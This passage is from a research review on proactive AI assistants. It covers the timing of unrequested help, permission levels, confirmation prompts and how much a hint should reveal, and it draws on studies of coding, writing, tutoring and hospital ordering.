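| After the developer declined an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit. Kuo and colleagues conclude that people welcome help at the boundaries of their work and resist it in the middle of a task. This fits the laboratory experiments. One developer described being "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code" after a commit.

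But offers made after an unclear instruction also come in the middle of a task, and the difference between their engagement rate and the rate after commits could be due to chance. Developers who decline an edit may dismiss the next offer because they have just rejected the AI's work, not because of the timing. One said the offers after declined edits felt "like advertisement". A fairer test would make the same offer either immediately or at the next commit, with the timing chosen at random.

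Engagement stayed steady over the five days, but the number of machines in active use fell from 18 to 8, so those who disliked the assistant may have stopped using it. Developers took 45 seconds on average to accept or copy code from a conversation the assistant had started, compared with 101 seconds when they had started it. But the assistant's own suggestions were more often ready-made edits, which take less effort to apply than example code. Faster acceptance is also a doubtful benefit, because only 27% of the developers considered the suggestions reliable.

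### The best moment for learning

These three studies measured productivity, acceptance and opinions. None tested what people could do afterwards without the assistant, so they can't show which timing builds skill.

The least annoying moment to interrupt could be a bad one for learning. An accounting student who has just finished a spreadsheet has attention to spare for an alert, but this is also when she would normally check her work. An alert at that point is easy to accept and replaces her own check. An alert in the middle of the work might annoy her but still teach her something. If she is about to copy a faulty formula into eleven more columns, an immediate correction keeps her from practising the mistake.

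Education research offers arguments for both fast and slow feedback. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) supports fast feedback, citing research that it helps students correct errors and remember material, and stops misconceptions from taking hold. The paper contrasts this with a teacher returning work days later, when the class has moved on. An assistant that waits ten minutes for a student to finish would avoid most of that problem.

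*Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) cites an older concern that students who receive the correct answer immediately may copy it without trying to understand it. It also cites strong evidence that detailed feedback containing the correct answer helps people learn. Both can be true if students receive the answer after making an attempt, as the chess students who improved most did.

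*Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) compared instant and delayed AI feedback for people learning to program. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but those who had to wait wrote more complex programs. The researchers suggest that the delay gave people a natural pause to reflect. But more complex programs are not necessarily better, and this result does not show what people could do later without feedback.

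A longer delay can put independent practice before help. *Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) models two learners who receive the same total amount of help, one in the first half of a course and the other in the second. In the model, independent work increases *B*, the range of approaches a learner has developed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Help narrows what the learner tries, with a strength proportional to 1 − *B*. If *B* starts at 0.2 and half a course of independent work raises it to 0.6, help has half as strong a narrowing effect when it comes second, because 1 − *B* has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4.

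The learner who gets help later therefore finishes the course more flexible if the range of approaches grows faster than the narrowing fades. If the narrowing fades quickly, early help may do less lasting harm because its effects have had longer to wear off. The model contains no human data. In the Berlin textbook trial, a compulsory ten-minute wait did not help students, which is a reason not to assume that the case favouring later help is typical.

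Waiting also shows the assistant whether the person needed help. When the assistant flagged the trainee bookkeeper's errors before she had looked, it took away 48 chances for her to find one herself. If it waits until she has checked the sheet and marked it as finished, it sends only the 32 alerts about errors she missed, so she keeps all her practice at checking and still learns what she overlooked.

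But errors can spread while the assistant waits. The treasurer may build a chart on the wrong total and have to redo it, which she might accept if she wants to learn but would resent if she doesn't. Even if she wants to learn, the assistant should point out the error before the accounts go to the members.

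## Asking permission and leaving the user in control

The treasurer might welcome an alert before the accounts go out but object to the assistant reading her other files or changing her formulas. Evidence on how permission affects people comes from studies of imagined office work, hospital software, simulated AI agents and writing, and from a survey of school students. Most of it covers how people feel or how well they do while using the software, and very little covers what they can do without it.

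### Permission to observe, to speak and to act

| Permission | What it allows | Why the treasurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| To observe | Reading the sheet as she works | It lists members who have not paid |
| To speak | Sending messages she did not ask for | She wants to look for her own mistakes first |
| To act | Changing the sheet or sending the accounts | She may have left out December on purpose |

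A user working on a spreadsheet can separately allow an assistant to observe, speak up unprompted, or act. If she only lets it observe, it already has the sheet when she asks why a total looks low, but it never interrupts her. If she also lets it speak up, it can alert her to an error in cell B14 and leave the correction to her. If she lets it act but not speak up, it can fix the error silently, and she may never learn that she made it. She can also narrow each permission, for example by allowing alerts but not solutions.

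Her consent doesn't cover the members whose payments appear in the sheet, who haven't agreed to let an AI system read about them. The permissions also overlap, because an assistant that asks whether it may act has to speak first.

### How people react to unrequested offers

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether unrequested help makes people feel less competent. In two experiments, full-time workers in the United States read a short scenario and imagined themselves preparing a client presentation as part of a consulting team.

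In the first experiment, 761 people read one of four versions of a workplace scenario. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and either the worker asked for help or the helper wrote first with "Hey, let me help you with this." The second experiment, with 571 people, used an invented PowerPoint assistant called PPointAI. Depending on the version, it helped when asked, offered help and waited for an answer, or announced that it had already made a draft presentation from the worker's data.

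Participants then rated their agreement with five statements about threat, for example that the helper made them question their competence, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They rated their willingness to accept the help on the same scale.

| Helper | How the help began | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Worker asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Colleague offered | 2.83 | 5.46 |
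| ChatGPT | Worker asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT offered | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PPointAI | Worker asked | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PPointAI | PPointAI offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PPointAI | PPointAI made a draft unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

People found help more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, whichever helper it came from. The increase was three times as large for the colleague as for ChatGPT. Unrequested help from the two was about equally threatening, so the difference came mainly from how little threat people felt when they had asked the colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that norms of give and take make people comfortable asking a colleague for a favour, and that these norms don't extend to software.

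Waiting for permission didn't make PPointAI's help less threatening. The offer scored slightly worse than the finished draft, though the difference could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that an offer implies the worker needs help, even if the worker declines it. But the automatic help was mild, because PPointAI attached the draft to a message and left the worker's own slides unchanged. The result might have been different if it had rewritten them.

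The effect was smaller than the word "threatening" suggests. Every average was below 4, the neutral point, so people tended to disagree that the help threatened them. Threat also explains only part of their reluctance. In the first experiment, willingness to accept help was 0.42 points lower for each additional point of threat. ChatGPT's offer raised threat by 0.33 points, which would account for about 0.14 of the 0.52-point fall in willingness. The rest could come from annoyance or doubts about the quality of the help.

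The main limitation is that participants received no help. They imagined a message and predicted their own reactions, so they couldn't discover that a tip was useful or get used to the assistant over time. The imagined assistant also never pointed out a mistake. An alert about B14 criticises the treasurer's work more directly than "let me help you with this", but it also gives her a better reason to listen. When Kotalwar and colleagues gave people corrections to their calculus, most welcomed the messages, although they had no job or reputation at stake.

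Even if the threat is real, it could either help or harm skill. A treasurer who dismisses an alert because it feels threatening may check the sheet herself, or she may leave December out of the accounts.

### Whether confirming an action makes people think

Many assistants ask for confirmation before they act. This lets the user stop a mistake, but it exercises her judgement only if she considers the action before approving it.

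Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors and other staff sometimes enter an order, such as a prescription, in the wrong patient's record. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a trial in which Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned staff in a large hospital system to see one of two prompts or no prompt. One prompt displayed the patient's name, gender and age and required a single click. The other kept the order screen closed until the person typed the patient's initials, gender and age.

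According to the abstract reproduced by Washington University in St. Louis (2013), the researchers counted orders that someone placed, quickly withdrew and then placed again for a different patient. This measure leaves out errors that nobody noticed. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that typing the details reduced wrong-patient orders by 41%. The single click also helped, but less. People can click without reading the screen, but they have to look at whose record is open to type the patient's initials and age.

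In Adelman's trial, typing the details added 6.6 seconds to each ordering session. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that a department introduced a similar step and recorded 35% fewer wrong-patient orders over eight weeks. The step added 6.2 seconds at first, but staff who knew the system better needed only 4.0. They may have learned where to type or started to fill in the boxes with less thought. Eight weeks is too short to tell whether the benefit would fade.

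A reminder can appear without interrupting the user. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, researchers examined about 2.6 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph. They didn't assign the photographs at random, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways, such as by arriving in less of a hurry.

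These prompts reduced slips, in which a person knows the right answer but acts on the wrong record. They didn't require anyone to reconsider whether a prescription was sensible. In Skitka's flight simulator, by contrast, the word "Verify" made no detectable difference. For the treasurer, answering "Apply this correction?" is like the single click, but saying which months the total should cover is like typing the patient's details, because she has to supply a fact that the correction depends on.

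### Approving an agent's plan

Confirming a plan is harder than confirming a patient's identity, because the user has to judge whether several steps will work. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks) on six everyday jobs, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. Some could edit the agent's plan before work began, some could approve or change each step as it happened, some could do both, and some could do neither.

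Three of the plans began with flaws. In every group, at least 73% of people misjudged each of these plans, mostly by trusting a plan that contained a mistake. People who could edit plans were no better at judging them, and their edits made the plans slightly worse on average because they damaged some correct ones. For the alarm, the agent got the right result 95% of the time when people left everything to it, but 75% of the time when they could edit the plan and then had to let it run.

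Approving individual steps clearly helped with only one task, planning a trip to Japan. The agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who saw each step had a chance to object. Their result was correct in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for people who didn't see the steps, so most still got the trip wrong. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and nobody who could approve steps but not edit the plan was able to fix it.

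Across all six jobs, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results, and both made the work more demanding. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, so current agents would make fewer of these mistakes. But people may look less carefully for errors they rarely see, so approval would not necessarily be more effective.

Well-placed confirmation requests can make supervision faster. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. One version of the agent asked for confirmation only at the end. The other also asked at points the researchers had calculated would minimise the expected total time, including the time to find an error and redo the work after it.

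The extra checks shortened the average task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced task time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check was also quicker because people only had to review the latest steps.

Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so people had far more reason to read every prompt carefully than someone whose assistant is wrong once in a hundred tasks. The calculation also schedules fewer checks as the agent becomes more accurate, which saves time but gives the user less practice at judging the agent's work. The researchers didn't test whether anyone became better or worse at this.

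### Writing assistants that users set up themselves

An assistant can let people decide in advance what it should comment on, instead of asking permission each time. In the week-long writing study by Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the 16 participants created their own "thought partners". They gave each partner a role, chose the events that would make it check the draft, and described in ordinary language when it should comment. For example, one participant set up a partner to combine the arguments for and against once the writer had presented both sides.

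The participants created 54 partners, 43 of them for help with ideas, evidence or reasoning rather than wording. Some started from the finished piece they had in mind and worked out what expertise it needed. Others started from their own weaknesses, including one who said, "I knew myself well enough to know what potential blockers I would have." Setting up a partner this way involves some self-monitoring, because the writer has to predict where the draft will go wrong.

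But people can only ask for warnings about problems they can foresee. The treasurer could have told her assistant to check that every total covers all twelve months, but if she had thought of that, she would probably have checked for herself. One writer made a similar complaint about partners that only asked questions, because a hint that something is missing is little use to someone who doesn't know what to add.

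The partners could offer suggestions but couldn't change the draft on their own. Writers had to click a tag to see its suggestion, then click "Help Me Write" to have the AI change the draft. They ignored 58% of the 1,100 tags, so they evidently felt free to refuse. But the AI wrote text for 244 (53%) of the 459 suggestions they opened, and they kept that text 84% of the time. One participant thought the button shouldn't always be available because "we are prone to just maybe always click it".

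Zhang and colleagues conclude that an assistant's freedom to raise an idea should be separate from its authority to change the document. Their study had no group with an ordinary assistant and didn't test anyone's writing without AI, so it can't show whether this separation protects skill.

### Authorship when the writer can refuse everything

*Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of unrequested suggestion. Fifteen people each outlined two stories, with 45 minutes per story. They thought the suggestions came directly from an AI system, but a hidden person watched their screen and face, chose among AI-written suggestions and decided when to send them. For one story, the suggestions were ready-made next sentences, which the writer could add with a click. For the other, they were questions about where the plot might go, which the writer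 could "like" but not insert.

Writers reported more autonomy and ownership when the AI offered questions than when it supplied sentences, but also more mental effort and time pressure. They thought the AI had contributed more when it supplied sentences. They were equally free to refuse both kinds of suggestion, so the difference in how much control they felt must have come from what the suggestions contained. Writers who accepted more suggestions also tended to feel less autonomous.

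Some participants felt that the AI had contributed a lot and that they had remained in control. Yin and colleagues think this happens when a suggestion inspires writers to develop their own ideas, and one participant said that ownership depends mainly on who had the idea. To test this explanation, the researchers estimated creativity by measuring how much new text changed the mix of words in the draft, then compared that estimate with how closely the text resembled the AI's suggestions. New words aren't necessarily good ideas, so this is weak evidence that the AI made anyone more creative.

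Participants also believed that the questions had improved their writing skills more than the sentences had (*p* = 0.04). This fits the idea that people learn more when help leaves them work to do, but it is self-reported. Participants had found the questions more demanding, and people may take effort as a sign of progress. The researchers could have tested whether skills improved by having each writer outline a third story without suggestions.

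### What learners will let a tutor observe

To help without being asked, an assistant needs some information about a person's work, but people consider some of that information more private than the rest. In *Help Me, But Don’t Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 330 students in grades 7 to 11 at three Chinese schools about AI tutors for mathematics.

| Information | Students willing to let the tutor use it |
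|---|---|
| The steps in their solutions | 74.5% |
| The kinds of mistakes they often make | 73.0% |
| How long they have been stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |
| None of these | 8.5% |

Students were more willing to share what they had written than signs of their behavior. Only 23% wanted a tutor to step in when they were distracted, compared with 74% when they were stuck partway through a problem. Many already had their own ways of refocusing, such as taking a break.

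A tutor could respect these limits and still give much of its help. In Kotalwar and colleagues' calculus experiment, almost all the volunteered messages responded to errors on the page, so a tutor with the same policy could still send nearly all of them without permission to measure how long someone had been stuck. A logic tutor like Deep Thought would lose more of its hints, because they depended partly on how long students took.

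Students were less divided about whether the tutor should offer help at all. If it could detect they were stuck, 52% wanted small hints that gradually became stronger, 20% wanted it to remind or help them unprompted, and 24% wanted help only when they asked. 3% rejected proactive help entirely.

These survey answers may not predict what students do with a real tutor. Only 3% said they would want the correct answer when stuck, but in one of the fractions experiments, most people with a chatbot mainly asked it for answers. The survey was anonymous, but the Chinese students joined it through their teachers, which might have encouraged them to give studious answers.

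### Feeling in control and keeping a skill

A person can have full control over an assistant and still miss out on practice. The chess students chose each time whether to press their button, but the button still held back their learning. People can also feel less in control without learning detectably less, as those with a proactive mentor did in the video experiment.

The treasurer could likewise set all three permissions as she wants and approve every correction herself, but the assistant would still find all the errors. To keep practising, she would have to withhold permission to speak until she had checked the sheet.

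She might find it easier to choose that rule before she starts than to refuse each tip as it arrives, since many of the chess students who kept pressing their button during games later chose to train without tips.

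## How much a tip should reveal and explain

The assistant can tell the treasurer too much even after she has checked her sheet and is ready for comments. It might point her to cell B14 and let her find the error, or give her a formula to paste. The evidence on this choice comes from simulated tutoring, quizzes about meals and exercise, shift planning, lecture notes and board games. Most of the help was unsolicited, but the board game players had to ask for it.

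### From an alert to a finished answer

The messages below all concern the missing December, in rough order of how much of the treasurer's reasoning they replace.

| Message | Example | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | "Check cell B14." | What is wrong, why, and how to correct it |
| Question | "Which months should this total include?" | Whether the formula matches her answer |
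| Hint | "Compare the end of the range with the last row of figures." | What the difference means and how to correct it |
| Explanation without an answer | "The months start in row 2, so the twelfth is in row 13." | How this applies to her formula |
| Answer with explanation | "Use =SUM(B2:B13), because the twelfth month is in row 13." | Whether the explanation is right |
| Bare answer | "Use =SUM(B2:B13)." | Why it is right, if she cares |

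The order of the last two is debatable. A bare answer leaves her to work out the reason, so in one sense it replaces less of her thinking than an explained answer does. But she can paste a bare answer without thinking, while an explanation gives her something to think about.

How much a message reveals also depends on the task and the reader. If a question has only two possible answers, explaining what is wrong with one gives away the other. An accountant might see the whole problem from the alert alone, while a beginner might make no progress with the hint.

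### How much language models give away

Teo and colleagues designed a game with a student and a teacher to measure when language models step in and how much they reveal. The student reasons through a problem in writing. The teacher has the correct solution and sees the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher can wait or send a message, up to one per problem. The student then continues from that point with the teacher's advice.

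A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the student. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 played the teacher. The 1,500 problems covered mathematics, finding faults in code, and brain teasers in equal numbers. Without help, the student solved 43% of them.

The researchers measured how often the teacher stepped in and how far into the student's original reasoning it did so. They also measured the net change in correct answers and whether the student then did better on a new problem that required the same skill.

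The models stepped in on 90% of problems, after seeing 18% of the reasoning on average. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. On code and brain teasers, it usually did so after the first 50 characters. Gemini 3 Flash stepped in far less often in mathematics, on 37% of problems and on 13% of those the student would have solved alone.

In a second version of the game, the teacher saw all the student's reasoning and was told whether the final answer was right before deciding whether and where to step in. The models stepped in on 54% of problems, but on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. They could hold back when they were told the student would succeed, but a real assistant has to decide without that information.

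Checking repeatedly also makes an assistant more likely to interrupt. The student's reasoning ran to roughly 1,200 characters, which gave a patient teacher about 24 chances to step in. A teacher with a 10% chance of stepping in each time would do so at least once on 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%, of problems. This is a problem for any assistant that monitors a screen for hours, though it doesn't explain GPT-5.2's results, since GPT-5.2 hardly waited.

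The messages helped with the problem at hand. They turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%, a net gain of about 20 percentage points. With full information, the net gain was 30 points and the models changed only 1.2% of answers from right to wrong.

On code problems, the student had a net gain of 24 points when the researchers made it answer immediately after the message, compared with 17 when it could keep reasoning. Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages often contained the solution or made it obvious, so the student only had to state it.

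### People as teachers

Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people to play the teacher, each on six of 30 brain teasers. The half who saw the reasoning piece by piece stepped in 74% of the time, on average after 74% of the reasoning. On the same puzzles, the models stepped in on 94% of attempts, on average after 24% of the reasoning. The people's messages also differed from the models'.

| What the message revealed | People | Models |
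|---|---|---|
| The full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| The answer without a full explanation | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Most or part of the solution | 29.7% | 46.6% |
| The key idea | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| A small correction | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Less, such as that an approach was wrong or that the student was right | 23.4% | 1.5% |

In one puzzle, a list of words changes letter by letter from BEETROOT to YOURSELF, and the student must work out what advice it represents. The student had only begun to describe the list when GPT-5.2 told it to read the first and last words aloud and added that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to". On another puzzle, a person wrote, "Brink contains an i. Try again", which pointed out the mistake but left the student to solve the puzzle.

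People were less restrained than the models when they had full information, stepping in 79% of the time compared with 71%. People also sent messages on 40% of the attempts that the student had got right, while the models sent none. Some of those messages praised the student and others pointed out a faulty step that had happened to lead to the right answer, which a teacher who only wanted correct answers would have no reason to do.

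Part of the difference may also arise because typing takes effort, which encourages people, but not models, to keep messages short. GPT-5.2 also sorted the messages into these categories, including some messages it had written itself.

### What the game can show about learning

The help did not transfer to new problems. The researchers gave the student 300 new problems, each with the student's earlier attempt at a related problem and the teacher's message. Its accuracy differed by between −4 and +4 percentage points from its accuracy without this material, depending on the subject, and none of the differences was clearly different from zero.

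This is weak evidence about human learning because the student model did not practise or change. It only had more text to read before answering. A record of its unaided attempt made no clear difference either, so perhaps no message would have helped it. The simulation also did not capture that a person might remember the advice, resent it or get tired.

The game is better evidence about the teachers, but newer models have since replaced them. Asking GPT-5.2 to step in only when necessary, or to guide the student's own reasoning, barely changed when or how often it stepped in on code. Kotalwar and colleagues' calculus tutor, which ran on a newer model, seldom stepped in. However, it had detailed rules for when to do so, and these may explain the difference as much as the model does.

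### Whether an explanation protects learning

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether an answer does less harm to learning when an explanation comes with it. They used a quiz in which people chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. People met each fact three times, first without help, then with the help being tested, and finally without help again.

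The researchers measured improvement as a share of the largest possible gain. If a person's score rose from *a* to *b*, the gain was (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), so going from 60% to 80% correct counted as 0.5. If the score fell, they divided the change by *a* instead. In each experiment, they compared a form of AI help with two kinds of feedback that people received after answering. One was only whether they were right, and the other also included an explanation.

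| AI help | People | Gain with the help | Later gain after AI help | Later gain after right-or-wrong feedback | Later gain after feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before choosing | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own choice, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only, before choosing | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

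All three forms of AI help improved people's choices while it was available. But people learned no more from a recommendation with an explanation than from hearing whether they were right. They learned about as much from an explanation alone as from feedback with an explanation, and the researchers found this again in a new sample.

People who saw only the explanation had very little left to work out. Someone who read that avocados are high in fat just had to find the meal with avocado and choose it. That small step seems to have been enough to make people use the fact, which they could ignore when the AI also gave the answer.

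The comparison is indirect because the three forms of AI help appeared in separate experiments. Arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the answer otherwise, which may have affected what people read. The AI was always right, and the final questions came within minutes, so the experiments didn't test the effect of wrong advice or whether learning lasted. No group received only an answer, so the experiments can't show whether adding an explanation helps people learn more.

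In the second experiment, people chose first and still showed no detectable learning from the recommendation and explanation that followed. This complicates the idea that an answer does no harm if it comes after an attempt. The same explanation did teach people something when it came with feedback on whether they were right. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a recent account of how people learn by checking AI, treats these as separate cases. In one, the AI explains its own recommendation before people know whether they were right. In the other, the explanation follows their answer and comes from another source.

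People who know they were wrong have a reason to find out why, while people reading a recommendation may only decide whether to switch. This could be why the chess students learned so much with automatic feedback, which told them when they had missed the best move. The treasurer might therefore learn more from "B14 leaves out December" than from "I recommend =SUM(B2:B13)", even if both came with the same explanation.

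### Later tests of explanations

Since Gajos and Mamykina's study, experiments have tested explanations with an AI that makes mistakes. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports one in which 964 people chose exercises for fictional characters, and the AI favoured the worse choice on 4 of 15 questions. The researchers compared six ways of giving help.

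The six groups showed no clear difference in what people learned. People who don't much enjoy effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations (*p* = 0.04), but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. People who enjoy such thinking learned no more from explanations alone. In Gajos and Mamykina's study, these people learned the most from explanations alone, so the two studies' findings conflict on who benefits.

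Leaving out the answer therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgement. When the AI was wrong, it gave a true but irrelevant explanation, for example that running would push a person to full intensity when that person wanted flexibility. Someone who works out the intended answer from such an explanation may feel that the choice is her own, and so question it less.

People may also read an explanation instead of checking the work. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of AI advice on shift plans, but the explanations did not detectably change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. The treasurer could likewise read a convincing explanation of row 13 without checking the row.

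### Explanations that address a likely mistake

People can still learn from a recommendation if its explanation is good enough. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary explanations, which give the reasons for the AI's choice, with contrastive ones, which explain why that choice is better than the one a person would probably make.

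Their system first picks the best exercise for a character, say pilates. A second model, trained on choices that people made without help, predicts the most likely wrong answer, say resistance training. The system then compares the two on features such as intensity and flexibility. For each feature *k*, it calculates

*d*ₖ = *w*ₖ × (*g*ₖ(pilates) − *g*ₖ(resistance training))

where *g*ₖ is how well an exercise suits the character on that feature, and *w*ₖ is how much weight an expert gives it. A positive *d*ₖ favours pilates. A language model then explains only the features on which the two exercises differ. It might say that resistance training builds muscle better, but that pilates does more for the flexibility this character wants.

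The researchers tested 628 people on five questions before and after 14 practice questions. The scores below allow for differences on the first test.

| Help during practice | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Recommendation compared with a randomly chosen alternative | 41% |
| Own choice first, then a comparison with the recommendation | 43% |
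| Recommendation compared with a predicted mistake | 47% |

Explanations that addressed a predicted mistake had an eight-point advantage over ordinary explanations, which is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.02). Their advantage over no AI is probably overestimated, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% during practice only from the groups with AI. Addressing a predicted mistake also did not make people more critical. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either type of explanation.

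For the treasurer, an ordinary explanation might be that B2:B13 covers every month. A contrastive one might be, "You might expect twelve months to end in row 12, but they start in row 2, so December is in row 13." She can see from this how she probably went wrong, and she can apply the same reasoning to any sheet with a heading in the first row.

An assistant that watches her work could read the formula she typed, so it wouldn't have to predict her mistake. However, people in the experiment who saw their own choice compared with the AI's did not learn detectably more than those who saw a predicted mistake, and they felt less competent and less free to choose. An impersonal remark about a common mistake may teach just as well and be less discouraging.

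### How much to write for someone

When an AI helps people take lecture notes, the problem is how much of the material it should process for them. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people who struggled with note-taking watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes each, using a different version of an AI tool for each video. All versions offered text unprompted, which people could drag into their own notes. After each video, people took a test without their notes, then revised their answers using the notes.

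| What the AI supplied | Average score without notes | Average score with notes | AI passages people edited after adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transcript | 11.9 | 13.3 | 26% |
| A short summary about every 15 seconds | 13.9 | 15.3 | 40% |
| Organised notes every minute or two | 10.3 | 12.1 | 8% |

People scored highest with the short summaries. The transcript left them more to do, but they had to decipher it while the lecturer kept talking. They ended up with the most text with the organised notes but scored lowest, even when they could consult the notes. One person said they expected the notes to help with the questions but "couldn't remember where it is".

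The timing of the text may explain part of the result. The summaries kept pace with the lecture, while the organised notes arrived in large blocks after the lecturer had moved on. Delivering organised notes every 15 seconds, or holding back the summaries for two minutes, could have separated the effect of timing from that of organisation. The study also had no version without AI and tested people only straight after each video.

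People liked the organised notes best, despite scoring lowest with them. They also rated the notes highest, on average, for how much reading them had improved their understanding (5.2 out of 7, against 4.8 for the summaries and 4.2 for the transcript).

### What people ask for and what they get

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026), players chose how much to ask the AI to reveal. In the study, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with a chat assistant, then two similar endgames alone. The assistant had the best next move from the start and could reveal it on request. Another 100 people played all three endgames without AI.

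People with the assistant finished the first game with 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without AI. In the later games, the difference was 0.25 discs, which could easily be chance. On average, then, the help neither taught people much nor held them back, but results varied with how they used it.

| What players or the assistant did more often | Correlation with discs in later games, without AI |
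|---|---|
| Players explained their thinking | +0.36 |
| The assistant described the position | +0.23 |
| Players asked for a move | −0.22 |
| The assistant named the best move | −0.24 |

The more often players asked for moves, the better they did in the assisted game (a correlation of +0.38) and the worse they did afterwards. One player wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds, won the assisted game with 33 discs, and then averaged 24 alone. Another, who told the researchers that the assistant was unhelpful, never asked for a move, lost the assisted game with 19 discs, and then averaged 36, which tied for the best result in the study.

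These are correlations, and people who think carefully about a game may both explain their thinking and learn faster. The result held when Li and colleagues controlled for players' first move, their confidence in it and their self-rated skill. But those measures hardly predicted later scores even among people without AI, so controlling for them can't rule out this explanation.

To test more directly how a player's wording affects the reply, the researchers rewrote real messages and sent them to the assistant again. The assistant named a move more often when they rewrote a message as a request for one, and described the board more often when they rewrote it as a question about the previous move. But players who explained their thinking did not always get a less revealing reply. Messages such as "I'm considering G2. Does this work?" were far more likely to get a reply that named the best move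 than other messages in which players explained their thinking.

A proactive assistant gets no such message before it steps in, so its designer has to choose how much it reveals by default. It could start with an alert and let the user click for more. But students using the early geometry tutor tended to skip to the most specific hint, and the treasurer might do the same. If the assistant asked her what she thinks is wrong before showing more, it would at least have something to respond to.

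### Explaining the interruption

"The twelfth month is in row 13" explains the error but not why the assistant mentioned it at that moment. The assistant might add, "I check totals when you save." The treasurer could then judge whether the message is worth her attention, or turn off a trigger she dislikes.

*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) tested explanations of why a tutor had given a hint. Some students could open a standard explanation, while others had one adapted to their characteristics. Those with the adapted version learned significantly more and felt they understood the hints better, but they tended to find the explanations somewhat more distracting and confusing.

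The group with the standard version had only 16 students, and both groups had explanations, so the study doesn't show that explaining a hint is better than not explaining it. Only seven students in that group opened the explanation, and three of those went beyond the first page. Of the nine who didn't open it, four saw no need for an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. If a designer puts the reason for a hint behind a button, many people will probably never read it.

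Some of the reasons an assistant gives for its tips could also teach people to check their own work. "This range is shorter than the column above it" gives the treasurer a sign to look for on the next sheet, whereas "You paused for 30 seconds" explains only how the assistant works. But the first reason also reveals what is wrong with B14, which turns an alert into a strong hint. If she wants to find the error herself, the assistant should withhold that reason until she has tried.

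An assistant could also say what it hasn't checked. In Skitka's flight simulator, students missed many events that their aid failed to announce. If the treasurer's assistant told her, "I checked the ranges but not the amounts", she would know that the lack of an alert doesn't mean a payment amount is right. Researchers could test such a notice by planting errors in both ranges and amounts, then counting how many wrong amounts people find with and without it.
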